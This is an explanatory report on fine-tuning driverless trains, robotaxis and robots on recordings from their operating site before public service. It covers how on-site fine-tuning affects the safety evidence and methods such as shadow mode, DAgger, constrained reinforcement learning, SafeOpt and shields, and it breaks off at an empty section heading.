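# Fine-tuning AI systems in their operating environment before revenue service: what it does to the safety evidence

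## Revenue service and the learning that comes before it

Fine-tuning in the operating environment means running an AI system where it will later work, recording what it encounters, and training it further on those recordings before it carries paying customers. Developers of driverless trains and robotaxis do this because a model trained on other lines or in other cities lacks experience of the new site's curves and lighting and of how drivers and pedestrians there behave. The extra training usually improves the system's performance at the site, but it also complicates the safety evidence because the system that opens to the public differs somewhat from the one that ran the earlier tests.

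The term "revenue service" comes from public transport. The Federal Transit Administration, which funds public transport in the United States, counts a vehicle as being in revenue service whenever anyone may board it and the operator expects to carry passengers. A free bus therefore qualifies, but a vehicle on a maintenance test or running empty to the depot does not. The start of revenue service matters for an AI system mainly because the vehicle, which until then ran empty or carried only staff and volunteers, begins to carry members of the public who assume the testing is finished.

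### The stages before opening

A railway reaches that point through a fairly standard sequence, which the Federal Transit Administration's *Oversight Procedure 54* (2023) sets out for the contractors who judge whether a new line is ready. Manufacturers test components and then finished equipment before it leaves the factory. After installation, crews run field tests on each item, then start-up tests to check that everything works as one system. Pre-revenue operations follow, in which staff train on the new line and rehearse emergencies with local fire and police. Safety certification is the last step before opening.

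Names for the later stages vary. Sydney and London use the term trial running for operating the complete system in its real environment, to the intended pattern of service, before revenue service. The Federal Railroad Administration's rule for a single American high-speed railway includes a stage called simulated revenue operations. Sydney Metro's *Full speed ahead as trial running starts on the new city section* (2024) describes the sequence on an earlier section of the city's driverless metro: integration tests of trains, signalling and stations, then trial running to a timetable, then accreditation, then passengers.

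The Southwest Metro, the newest part of the same network, gives an idea of how much testing comes before revenue service. The first train moved onto the converted line in April 2025, and the NSW Government's *Simulated passenger testing brings SW Metro a step closer* announced tests with up to six trains at once before trial running could begin. Trial running took five weeks and covered more than 130 scenarios, including a simulated train fire from which emergency crews evacuated around 300 volunteers. Sydney Metro's *Southwest Metro completes trial running phase* (2026) reports that trains had run 24,235 of the required 30,000 km by 1 September 2026, so test running had to continue after trial running ended. The national rail safety regulator gave its final approval on 21 October and the line opened on 30 October, according to OKDIARIO's *Una vía de tren de 130 años convertida en metro sin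 conductor*, a Spanish news report. Each train must also run at least 500 km before it may carry passengers, according to Sydney Metro's *Sydney's new driverless trains start passenger services*.

One purpose of pre-revenue running, according to the American Public Transportation Association (APTA), is "to identify previously unidentified hazards or safety concerns". But the Federal Transit Administration warns that during testing the new facilities "present new and unknown risks to the community" as well as to workers.

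Most driverless metros use very little machine learning. They run on conventional control software and depend on a clear track. Sydney fitted 360 platform doors on the new section, and Honolulu's line, the largest automated transit system in the United States according to Fortune's *'The transit world is where innovation goes to die'* (2026), runs on an elevated structure. Machine learning is used when the train has to detect its surroundings with its own sensors.

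A train now being tested on Moscow's Big Circle Line is one such case. Российская газета's *Первые поездки беспилотного поезда метро с пассажирами планируется начать в 2027 году* (2026), an article in a Russian state newspaper, relays the mayor's account of the tests. The train combines lidar (laser ranging) with machine vision to recognise objects up to 200 metres ahead. It runs only at night, without passengers, and with a driver in the cab as the law requires. It covered more than 4,000 km in its first six months. The mayor says that the driver never had to intervene and that passenger trips will begin in 2027. A later item from a Moscow radio station, Говорит Москва's *Дептранс Москвы сообщил об успешных испытаниях беспилотного поезда метро*, gives the distance as more than 10,000 km. These claims come from the city, which is testing the train on its own metro, and neither distance figure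 comes with a count of the software versions used.

Robotaxi companies follow a similar sequence on public streets. They first drive sensor-equipped cars around a city to build a detailed map. Then the cars drive themselves with a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary. Next come rides with nobody at the wheel, at first for staff and finally for the public. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, prepares new cities in roughly this way. Its competitor Zoox began testing in Atlanta in spring 2025. CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* reports that the company's vehicle, which has no steering wheel, will start in a few northwestern districts and carry only employees and their family and friends, with an early-rider programme due in 2027. Robotaxis share the road with the public from their first kilometre, whereas a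 railway can do much of its testing behind fences or at night on an empty line.

The start of revenue service is a useful but blurred dividing line, because a service may open in stages. Asianet Newsable reports that Chennai's metro plans to keep two operators on its driverless trains at first and to run without them by mid-2027. An early-rider programme like Zoox's falls somewhere between staff rides and general availability.

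### Fine-tuning and the terms around it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, the French railway SNCF, Thales and other firms, gives the standard description of supervised learning. The training procedure takes labelled examples (x, u) and searches for parameters θ that bring the function h_θ as close as possible to the target function, which gives the right answer u for every input x. For an obstacle detector, x is a camera image and u is a label such as "person on track" or "clear".

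Fine-tuning takes a model that already has serviceable parameters, θ₀, and continues training it on a smaller and more specific dataset, here the recordings from one line or one city, to produce new parameters, θ₁. Estimation error, one of the errors that Delseny and colleagues list, suggests why this helps. A training set is only a sample of the inputs that a system can meet, and estimation error is the gap between the best function that the sample allows and the best that this type of model could reach. Recordings from the site add to the sample where the system will work.

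The operating environment is the actual line, street network or site, with its weather, equipment, traffic and people. The operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions under which the developer intends the system to operate, such as a maximum speed, tunnels only, or no heavy snow. *Railway AI Systems*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, advises developers to keep separate views of the conditions that are possible, expected and currently supported, since comparing them exposes gaps.

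A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Some of the evidence comes from a hold-out set, which is data the developer keeps out of training so that it can test the system on examples it has not seen. More comes from shadow mode, in which a model runs on live inputs and its outputs are logged but control nothing, so that engineers can compare what it would have done with what the driver or the older system did. The rail term "shadow running" is easily confused with this, but in TfL's *Trial Operations underway ahead of Elizabeth line opening next year* (2021) it meant running real trains to a real timetable before the line opened.

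A frozen model is one whose parameters stay fixed until a new version comes out. A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks the system during operation and triggers a safe response when the system crosses a limit. On a train, that response is usually braking.

The terms "exploration" and "exploitation" come from reinforcement learning, which Delseny and colleagues define as a system learning by interacting with its environment to maximise long-term reward. The system can either exploit, by taking the action that has worked best so far, or explore, by trying an action whose result it does not yet know. A delivery robot has to try new routes to find a shorter one, but it will often be late if it keeps trying them.

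An obstacle detector that learns from labelled recordings does not choose between exploration and exploitation, but the two words are useful in a wider sense for any learning from a site. Exploration then means operating in situations whose outcome nobody yet knows, in order to learn from them. The first wet night on a new line is exploration, even if the timetable and the weather brought it about. Exploitation means using what the system has learned about the place to perform better there. The white paper's distinction between passive and active data collection helps separate these cases. Collection is passive when it does not depend on the model's decisions, as when a train records everything on a fixed timetable. It is closer to active when a robotaxi's own manoeuvres change the traffic it then records.

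### What happens to the model at opening

A developer who has fine-tuned a system on site has to decide whether it stops learning when revenue service begins. Developers usually choose one of three arrangements.

In the simplest approach, the developer fine-tunes the model on site during trial running, fixes its parameters, tests the frozen model and opens with it. Delseny and colleagues restrict their whole analysis to learning that ends before the system enters service, which they consider a reasonable first step towards certification. The weakness is that the site keeps changing. Contractors put up new signs, trees grow and the operator buys different trains, but the model was fine-tuned only on the line as it was before opening.

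With periodic releases, the model in service is also frozen, but the developer keeps collecting data, trains a successor away from the vehicles and replaces the old version from time to time. Engineers can test a fixed model before each release, but they must repeat the tests, in full or in part, each time. The white paper distinguishes offline learning, which relies on a frozen training set, from online learning, which relies on data from operation. Periodic releases don't fit neatly into either category, because the data come from operation but the training ends before the new version is released.

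With continual learning in service, the system repeatedly updates its parameters from its own operation while it carries passengers, so there is no interval between learning and revenue service. In the extreme case, the model changes during a single shift, and nobody tests the updated model before it acts.

### One version in one environment

Test evidence always concerns a particular version of a system in a particular environment. Suppose version 1 has run for a thousand nights on line A without an incident. That is good evidence that version 1 is safe on line A. If the operator moves it to line B, the environment changes and the thousand nights count for less. If the developer then fine-tunes it on line B, the version changes too. The central difficulty is that the developer must choose between a version with a long record that isn't adapted to line B and an adapted version with hardly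 any record.

Updates to ordinary software raise a milder form of the problem. London's Elizabeth line had four software upgrades scheduled during trial running, according to Crossrail's *Trial Running Explained*, and the project planned to suspend the programme while engineers tested and commissioned the new signalling and control configurations. TfL scheduled further changes to the train, signalling and tunnel ventilation software for the next phase, trial operations. Part of the line's mileage was therefore run on software that was later changed.

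When engineers change conventional code, however, they can list the changed instructions and argue that the rest of the program behaves as before. This argument is much harder to make for a learned component because, as Delseny and colleagues point out, data rather than instructions essentially determine its behaviour. When the parameters move from θ₀ to θ₁, the output can change for any input, including inputs unlike anything in the new recordings. A few thousand images of wet platforms might alter the response to a dry embankment, and the list of changes would show only that the parameters are new.

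An update does not change the brakes, the doors, the radio links or the training of the staff, so the evidence about them stands. It is debatable whether the record of the learned part still counts, and how large a change has to be before that record starts again from zero.

### An invented example

The railway in this example and its figures are invented. Ten driverless trains carry a camera-based obstacle detector, which its developer first trained on recordings from other lines. During 180 days of trial running without passengers, each train covers 400 km a day, so the fleet covers 10 × 400 × 180 = 720,000 km. The developer fine-tunes the detector on what the trains record. The target for revenue service is at most one dangerous miss per million km. A dangerous miss is a failure by the detector to report a person or hazardous object on the track in time for the train to stop.

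The invented fleet runs much farther than the trains in the real projects. It would complete the 30,000 km that Sydney required in seven and a half days, and it covers about as much in one day as the Moscow train did in its first six months. That is still too little to show that the detector meets the target. A detector that exactly met the target would average 0.72 dangerous misses over the whole period, so a good detector is quite likely to have a clean record, and a somewhat worse one could well have one too. That calculation also assumes that the detector never changes. If the developer updates it every 30 days, with the last update on day 150, six versions share the 720,000 km, and the version in use when the service opens to the public has driven 120,000 km.

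## How a system is fine-tuned on its future operating environment

Each of the six detector versions in the invented example would come from the same cycle. The trains record their runs, engineers select scenes to train on, and annotators label them. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the labelled scenes, tests it and installs it on the trains, which begin recording again. This supervised loop is usual for a system that recognises things. A system that also chooses actions can learn from a safety driver's corrections or from its own trials.

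### From a recorded run to a new version

Deutsche Bahn and SNCF, the German and French national railways, have documented the first half of the loop in R2DATO, a European Union research project on automated trains. *D7.4* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2025) describes a train that records continuously during regular service, using cameras, lidar and satellite positioning. An onboard logger stores the raw data until the train parks, then sends it over a fixed connection to a data centre. Software there checks, compresses and filters the files. All the sensors must share one clock, because a label on a camera image has to match the lidar points from the same instant, and a train at 80 km/h moves 2.2 metres in a tenth of a second.

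Engineers then choose which frames to label, because there are too many to label them all. Deutsche Bahn's cameras took 4.67 frames a second, so one camera produces about 16,800 frames an hour, and on open track most of them look alike. Engineers look for scenes that the model handles badly or that are missing from its training data. Deutsche Bahn links the position of each recording to weather records, so staff can search for fog or for snow on the rails. For the joint dataset, it picked two ordinary platform scenes, one of them crowded, a station at night, and a train arriving beside waiting passengers. SNCF deliberately chose runs with raindrops on the lens. Together, the two railways annotated eight scenes with a little over 200 frames, or about 43 seconds of recording at Deutsche Bahn's frame rate.

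To label a scene, an annotator draws a box around each object and gives it a class, such as "person" or "train", and an identity that it keeps from frame to frame. In the project, an existing model proposes labels, people correct them, and automatic checks look for contradictions between sensors. The model labels tracks and poles well, but people have to label smoke, trespassers and half-hidden objects. The procedure is weakest when the model misses a person in its first pass, because the reviewer then has to notice that a box is missing.

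To fine-tune the model on n labelled examples (xᵢ, uᵢ), the developer defines a loss, L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ), where ℓ penalises the difference between the model's output h_θ(xᵢ) and the correct label uᵢ. Training starts from the existing parameters θ₀ and repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η scales each step, and developers usually keep it small in fine-tuning to preserve what the model already does well.

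The developer then tests the new version on a hold-out set, ideally made up of whole runs. At 80 km/h and 4.67 frames a second, the train moves less than five metres between frames, so neighbouring frames are very similar. If they are split between the training and hold-out sets, the test measures little more than memorisation. The developer should also test the old version on the same hold-out set, to find regressions as well as the average gain. Engineers then convert the model for the onboard computer, check that the conversion has not altered its outputs, and install it, often on one vehicle first.

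### A detector fine-tuned on two rail datasets

The same project also completed the training and testing steps of the loop. In *D7.5*, Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues (2025) started from Faster R-CNN, a 2015 detector design that proposes image regions likely to contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. Their copy was already trained on COCO, a general photo collection with 2.5 million labelled objects. They fine-tuned it separately on two public rail datasets. OSDaR23 comes from the railway in Hamburg, and the other has 12,205 frames from a test centre in Görlitz. *RailGoerl24* (2025), the paper that introduced the Görlitz dataset, rates the public rail datasets as far inferior to those for roads.

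The team split the data by scene. It used 38 of the 45 Hamburg scenes for training and put the other 7 into a single group for testing and validation. It used 49 of the 61 Görlitz scenes for training and the other 12 for testing and validation.

A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the annotator's box closely enough. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the proportion of detections that are correct, and recall is the proportion of real objects that the detector finds. In the deliverable's example, a detector reports 90 pedestrians in a scene with 100, and 80 of those detections are correct, so its precision is 0.89 and its recall is 0.80. Average precision summarises the balance between precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, and mean average precision (mAP) averages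 that figure over the object classes.

At an IoU of 0.75, fine-tuning raised mAP by 181% on the Hamburg test scenes and by 180% on the Görlitz ones, so each detector scored about 2.8 times as high as the original on unseen scenes from the dataset it was fine-tuned on. Part of the Görlitz gain came from bicycles, and that part is weak evidence because only two sequences contain a bicycle. The bicycle is standing on the track in one and lying on the rails in the other, but the rest of the picture is much the same in both.

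In March 2026, the team ran a harder test of all three detectors on Deutsche Bahn's four scenes from the joint dataset, each 11 to 15 seconds long. They left out SNCF's scenes because the French annotators had followed a different scheme. In the table, mAP is an average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and a dash marks a class the comparison did not cover.

| Detector | Person, mAP | Person, IoU 0.5 only | Train, mAP | Bicycle, mAP |
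|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (COCO) | 0.345 | 0.617 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fine-tuned on Hamburg | 0.281 | 0.437 | 0.027 | – |
| Fine-tuned on Görlitz | 0.356 | 0.596 | – | 0.000 |

The Hamburg detector detected a few distant trains in the dark that the original had missed. It also became worse at finding people, which matters more for an obstacle detector. The Görlitz detector hardly differed from the original. The bicycle column supports no conclusion because the test scenes contained only two bicycles.

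In their conclusions, Neumaier and colleagues call the gains of 180% and 181% "irrefutable evidence" that generic detectors are insufficient for autonomous rail. The later scores support a narrower claim, that fine-tuning helped a great deal on scenes from the same recordings but helped little or did harm on new railway scenes. Four short scenes are too few to settle the size of either effect. For an operator, this is an argument for recording on the line where the trains will run, since rail data from elsewhere may be a poor substitute.

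### When the site rarely shows what matters

Data recorded on the right line can still lack useful examples. When Bane NOR, which owns Norway's railway tracks, asked IBM for a model to find defects, it had about 600,000 photographs from 2023 of rails, sleepers and fasteners. According to IBM Research's *How IBM built an AI model to discover railroad defects*, the photographs had no usable labels, and very few showed defects because the track is in fairly good condition.

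If one photograph in 10,000 showed a certain kind of crack, to take an invented figure, the collection would contain about 60 of them, and an annotator who labelled 5,000 pictures at random would most likely find none. So the team looked where defects were more likely, on track that had gone a long time without major maintenance and on rails near stations, where trains brake and accelerate. They also ran an early version of the model over unlabelled pictures, labelled those in which it found possible defects, and trained the next version on the result. Bane NOR's engineers came to choose the relevant images, and IBM's researchers drew the labels.

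This kind of search is efficient but skews the data. A model finds more of the defects that resemble those in its training data, and a type that it misses stays out of the next training set too. The labelled pictures also contain far more defects than real track does, so the false-alarm rate on them is a poor guide to how many false alarms an inspector will have to check. For both reasons, the model should be tested on pictures selected without its help.

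Bane NOR planned a test that could serve this purpose. IBM handed over the model with its own test results, and Bane NOR then began validating it on images from 2024 and 2025 that the model had not seen. The article describes the method but gives no accuracy figures. An error would also be less serious than on a driverless train, because the model only supplies findings for maintenance staff to review.

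### Shadow mode

Once trains are running every day, comparing the old and new versions of a model can help engineers find informative scenes. In shadow mode, the candidate version runs beside the version in control, and software marks the moments when their outputs differ, or when the candidate would have braked and the driver did not. Suppose the two detectors on the invented railway disagree once every 100 km. The fleet covers 4,000 km a day, so engineers get 40 cases a day to examine. At 80 km/h and Deutsche Bahn's frame rate, one camera on each train would record about 840,000 frames a day across the fleet.

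Shadow mode is comparatively safe because an untested model cannot move the train. But the onboard computer needs enough capacity to run both versions, or the candidate could slow down the one in control. The comparison also misses any person whom both detectors overlook, because the software marks nothing when they agree. Finding such cases requires an independent reference, such as lidar, a driver's report or a person who checks a random sample of the frames.

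A second limit is that a recording cannot show how the candidate's own actions would have changed what it saw next. This matters little for an obstacle detector, since the view ahead would be the same whichever detector was running, at least until the train brakes. But a model that steers a car or sets its speed affects what it sees next. If the candidate would have slowed down well before a junction, it would have arrived a few seconds later and met different traffic, which is not on the recording. Shadow mode shows the first decision on which the two versions differ, but not what would have followed from the candidate's choice.

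### Learning from a safety driver's interventions

The same difficulty appears in training. The simplest way to teach a model to drive, called behavioural cloning, is to record what a skilled driver did in each situation and train the model to do the same. Skilled drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain very few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. When the model makes a small error and drifts, it has hardly any training for its new position and is more likely to make another error.

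Mistakes can grow roughly with the square of the number of decisions in a trip. Suppose the model makes T decisions, and ε is its chance of a wrong decision in situations like those in the recordings. If every mistake were isolated, it would make about εT mistakes. In the worst case, the first mistake, at step t, makes all T − t later decisions wrong too, and the average rises to about εT²/2. A car that decides ten times a second makes 1,000 decisions in 100 seconds. If ε is one in 10,000, it would average 0.1 mistakes if they were isolated and 50 in the worst case.

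In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developer trains a first model on the expert's recordings and lets it drive, at first perhaps sharing control with the expert. The expert then labels each situation the model encountered with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains, and repeats the process with the new model. After a few rounds, the data include the situations that the model's own errors lead to and show how to recover from them. If the expert can always recover from a mistake within a few steps, the total error grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T².

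Original DAgger is better suited to a simulator than to a street, because few people can say how they would have steered at each instant of a drive they did not control, and letting a weak first model drive on a street is hazardous. With a safety driver on board, developers commonly use a variant in which the model drives until the safety driver takes over. The driver's actions from that moment become the new labels, which correct the model in situations that it produced itself.

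Such labels need careful handling. A driver takes over a second or two after the system's mistake, so if the developer treats everything before the takeover as good driving, the model learns the mistake. The absence of a takeover does not prove that the driving was right either, because some drivers tolerate more than others and their attention varies. A very good record can also leave few corrections to learn from. If the driver on Moscow's test train never had to intervene, as the mayor says, it has produced no such corrections.

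### Reinforcement learning on the real equipment

Both methods so far rely on a person who knows the right answer, but reinforcement learning needs only a reward, a number that measures how well each attempt went. Suppose a train has to stop with its doors opposite the platform doors. The reward could fall with every centimetre of error and with every jolt. No one has to know the ideal brake command for a wet rail and a full train, as long as the train can measure where it stopped.

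The rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation is a policy, π. Training from an existing policy π₀ usually aims to maximise

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] − β · E[KL(π ‖ π₀)].

The first part is the average total reward, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. The second part penalizes moving away from the old policy, π₀. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the sum of π(a) · ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the possible actions a, and the developer sets its weight, β.

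If the old policy chose gentle braking 70% of the time and hard braking 30%, and the new one chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.12. If both policies instead have two actions, one of which the old policy chose once in a thousand times and the new one chooses half the time, the divergence is 2.76, or about 24 times as much. The penalty therefore discourages actions that the old policy almost never took, which also have the least evidence behind them. But it is an average over the situations that come up in training, so a large change in a rare situation adds very little to it. It also doesn't account for danger, so developers need separate limits to keep hazardous trials off real equipment.

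The clearest results so far come from robots that handle objects. Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley trained robot arms in a laboratory, directly on tasks such as assembling parts, while a person stepped in to correct them (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*). The arms reached near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task. On average they succeeded twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported on robots that folded laundry in homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. It trained them on demonstrations, their own attempts and human corrections, and says this more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

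Halving the failure rate is a large gain for a robot that folds boxes, which usually ruins only a box when it fails. A train or car would still be far from ready after the same improvement if it failed often, and a vehicle cannot fail hundreds of times in traffic to learn.

### Weights, maps, thresholds and calibration

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which are the parameters of its neural network. Engineers can also adapt a system to a site by changing the settings and stored data around the model, and those changes affect the earlier safety evidence differently. Companies often say that a system has "learned" a place when the model itself may not have changed.

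A map stores the locations of things such as tracks, signals or lanes. If engineers correct the position of one signal, the system may behave differently near that signal, but the detector still gives the same output for the same image. Maps and models aren't fully separate, because map data can also be used for training. Europe's Rail's *D27.5* (2025) explored combining infrastructure data with labelled scenes from a railway in Berlin to enrich training data.

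The system acts on a detection only when its confidence is above a set threshold. Neumaier and colleagues point out that an operator could lower this threshold to miss fewer people, but would get more false alarms. The change affects every place at once, but engineers can predict the direction of the effect. If they have kept the confidence scores from earlier tests, they can work out the new error rates without running the model again.

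Calibrating a sensor means measuring its exact position, angle and lens distortion, which technicians must do on each vehicle and repeat after repairs. Calibrating a model means adjusting its confidence scores so that, for example, about 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. A model calibrated on one line may be miscalibrated on another, even if its weights are identical.

A developer can also change a system's operating rules. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 after some of its cars drove into flooded roads in Texas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), the company responded by tightening the weather-related constraints on its cars while it worked on additional software safeguards. Such a constraint keeps cars out of a situation they handle badly but doesn't change how they handle it.

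### Waymo in Denver and Detroit

These distinctions make it hard to tell what a robotaxi company does when it enters a new city. Waymo has outlined its procedure several times. It starts with manual driving, as is usual for robotaxis, and then moves to self-driving with a specialist at the wheel. In Waymo (2023), the specialists reported local peculiarities to the engineers, who also tested the software in a virtual replica of the place. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares performance in each new city with a proven baseline and refines its AI "as needed" for local nuances, "which are becoming fewer with every city". The cars then receive the changes through regular software releases.

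Waymo followed this order in Detroit. It announced that it would drive manually around the city before moving to autonomous operation (CBS News, *Waymo introducing its autonomous ride service to Detroit in coming weeks*). By April 2026 the cars were driving themselves with a trained specialist at the wheel (Muller, 2026, Axios), and in early October the specialists left the driving seat (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had first mapped the streets and then adapted its software to local lighting and traffic safety configurations. When fully autonomous testing began, only employees could ride, and Waymo gave no date for opening the service to the public.

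Denver was some months ahead. Waymo's *From the road* (2025) announced a fleet of older Jaguars and newer vans running different generations of its system. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) says that in July 2026 the company was about to take the specialists out of the cars there and would offer rides to employees first. CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* reports that the first public riders came from a sign-up list and that the service area covered 60 square miles.

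Accounts of Waymo's preparations in Denver differ on whether they include training. Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities* lists "training the driving system" among them and attributes the list to a Waymo spokesperson, citing The Colorado Sun. But The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that the company spoke of "familiarizing the Waymo driver with the city", which could mean fine-tuning, mapping or simply test drives.

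Waymo gives more detail about how its system learned to drive in snow, though most of that learning took place elsewhere. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes tens of thousands of miles driven in snowy conditions in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, along with closed-course tests of lost traction and year-round simulation. The software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from bare road and adjusts speed and braking to match. Waymo treats training and validation as separate steps. In July 2025 a Waymo director told officials in Boston that the company had "not yet validated" driverless operation in snow, according to The Denver Gazette (2025).

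A developer can choose how long to test in a city before opening, but it can't control the conditions there during that time. Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* reports that Denver had its warmest winter in decades just when Waymo had expected to test in extreme conditions. Public rides began anyway in September 2026, and in late November the company was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times.

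Waymo also says it is building one system for all its cities. Waymo (2022) wrote of applying lessons from one city in another "without overfitting our technology to a single territory". Overfitting means learning the details of the training examples so closely that performance suffers elsewhere. If cars in every city use the same weights, an update prompted by a problem in Denver would also reach cars in Phoenix, and engineers would have to look for regressions in both cities.

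An outsider can't tell from these statements how many Denver or Detroit recordings went into training, whether they changed the weights, which local scenes Waymo held back for testing, or how much of its testing for the older cities it repeats before a release. It is therefore unclear whether a car in Denver runs on a model trained on Denver recordings or on the model used elsewhere with a new map.

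## Exploration: the risk created by learning in the field

A model learns much more from conditions it has rarely encountered than from more ordinary runs. Waymo expected to test in a harsh Denver winter for much the same reason that Deutsche Bahn's staff search their recordings for fog. But the developer also has the least evidence that the model is safe in these rare conditions.

Suppose the detector on the invented railway has passed track workers 3,000 times in dry weather and ten times in thick fog, and has detected them every time. If it missed them on one foggy pass in ten on average, it would still have about a 35% chance of detecting them on all ten passes. At that rate, 3,000 passes without a miss would be practically impossible. More passes in fog would therefore improve both the training data and the evidence, but collecting them requires running the train in fog.

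The danger is greater when the system decides what to try. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that common methods explore by choosing actions at random or by treating untried actions as promising, with no attempt to avoid danger. A method that consistently follows a new plan could be even more dangerous because the risky behaviour can last longer. A car testing a smaller gap to cyclists might continue for hours, whereas it can correct a brief odd steering movement within a tenth of a second.

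The same paper argues that a little prior knowledge often makes such trials unnecessary. Someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. Engineers often program this kind of knowledge in directly, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is hard to claim for a city street.

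### A limit on expected cost

Engineers can express the aim of safe learning as an optimisation problem with two separate quantities. The reward rₜ measures performance, as before, and a cost cₜ measures harm, for example 1 when a train comes dangerously close to someone and 0 otherwise. The developer looks for the policy π that maximises the average total reward, J_R(π), while satisfying

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

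where d is the highest expected cost that the developer will accept. The alternative is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. Zhao (2023), in *How to ensure a safe control strategy?*, objects to this practice in train control, because a developer finds out whether the penalty for speeding was large enough only after several simulations.

The constraint is weaker than it looks because it applies to an average. Suppose γ is 1, no run can cost more than 1, and d is 0.01. A policy that causes one dangerous approach in every 100 runs meets the limit exactly. If ten of every 1,000 runs fall on foggy nights, the policy could fail on all ten and still comply.

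It also matters when the limit applies. Many algorithms aim only for a final policy that satisfies it. Suppose training takes 1,000 runs, with a dangerous approach on 20% of the first 200, 5% of the next 300 and 0.4% of the last 500. The final policy is well within the limit, but we would expect 40 + 15 + 2 = 57 dangerous approaches during training.

A common way to solve the problem makes such a history quite likely. The algorithm maximises J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where λ is a weight on the excess cost. It raises λ when the measured cost is above d and lowers λ when the cost is below d. The correction therefore comes after the harm has occurred, which doesn't matter in a simulator but is unacceptable on a street.

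A developer can set a stricter requirement: with probability at least 1 − δ, no dangerous event happens at any point in training. No algorithm can guarantee this without prior knowledge, because its first action might cause such an event. The main protections differ in what engineers must know before learning starts.

### Growing a safe set

Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause published SafeOpt in 2015. The method starts from a setting that engineers already know to be safe and works outwards. It suits systems with a few adjustable settings, such as the speed at which a train may approach a station.

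After each trial, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the safety margin at every setting x, with a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The lower confidence bound is ℓ(x) = μ(x) − kσ(x), where a larger k makes the bound more cautious. Engineers also supply a number L, the most that the margin can change when the setting changes by one unit. If the margin must be at least h, the algorithm adds a new setting x′ to the safe set when some setting x already in the set satisfies

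ℓ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h.

It then identifies the settings in the safe set that might beat the best one found so far, and those near the edge that might enlarge the set. It tries the one whose result is most uncertain, updates the model and repeats.

In an invented example, a train starts braking at a marker 250 metres before a danger point and must stop at least 50 metres short of it. Engineers assume that each extra km/h reduces the distance left between the stopped train and the danger point by at most 6 metres. Trials at 50 km/h give a lower bound of 150 metres on that distance, and 150 − 6 × 16 = 54, so speeds up to 66 km/h enter the safe set. A trial at 66 km/h gives a lower bound of 78 metres, which extends the set to 70 km/h, and a trial at 70 km/h gives 57 metres, which extends it to 71 km/h. If the train brakes at 1 m/s², the true limit is 72 km/h. The algorithm takes smaller steps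 as it approaches this limit and stops at 71 km/h without having tested an unsafe speed.

All of this depends on the assumptions. If rain halves the braking rate on the night of the first trial at 66 km/h, the train needs 336 metres to stop and runs 86 metres past the danger point. The calculation was correct for a dry rail but did not include rain as a variable. SafeOpt also cannot reach a safe region that lies beyond an unsafe one. The number of trials it needs grows quickly with the number of settings, so it could tune a braking curve but not the millions of weights in a neural network.

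### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield checks each action before the vehicle carries it out. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues published the method for reinforcement learning in 2018, and Zhao illustrates it with a train on a section with a 120 km/h limit. The engineers first write down the rules that the speed must stay between 1 and 119 km/h and that the train must coast between accelerating and braking.

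They then need a model of how the train can respond to each command. From the rules and the model, software works out the states from which the train can always keep obeying the rules, whatever its surroundings do. During learning, the policy proposes a command, and the shield lets it through if it would keep the train within those states and otherwise substitutes a safe one. The shield has to look ahead, because a train travelling at 118 km/h and accelerating at 1.2 m/s² would exceed 122 km/h a second later.

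Engineers must therefore know the rules and the train's behaviour beforehand, and the shield must be able to measure the current state. Speed is easy to measure, but a shield against hitting people would need their locations, and on the invented railway these come from the detector that is still learning.

Zhao notes two further weaknesses. The final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay active after training. The policy may also never learn to avoid these actions by itself, because the shield always replaces them.

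### A shield on simulated urban trains

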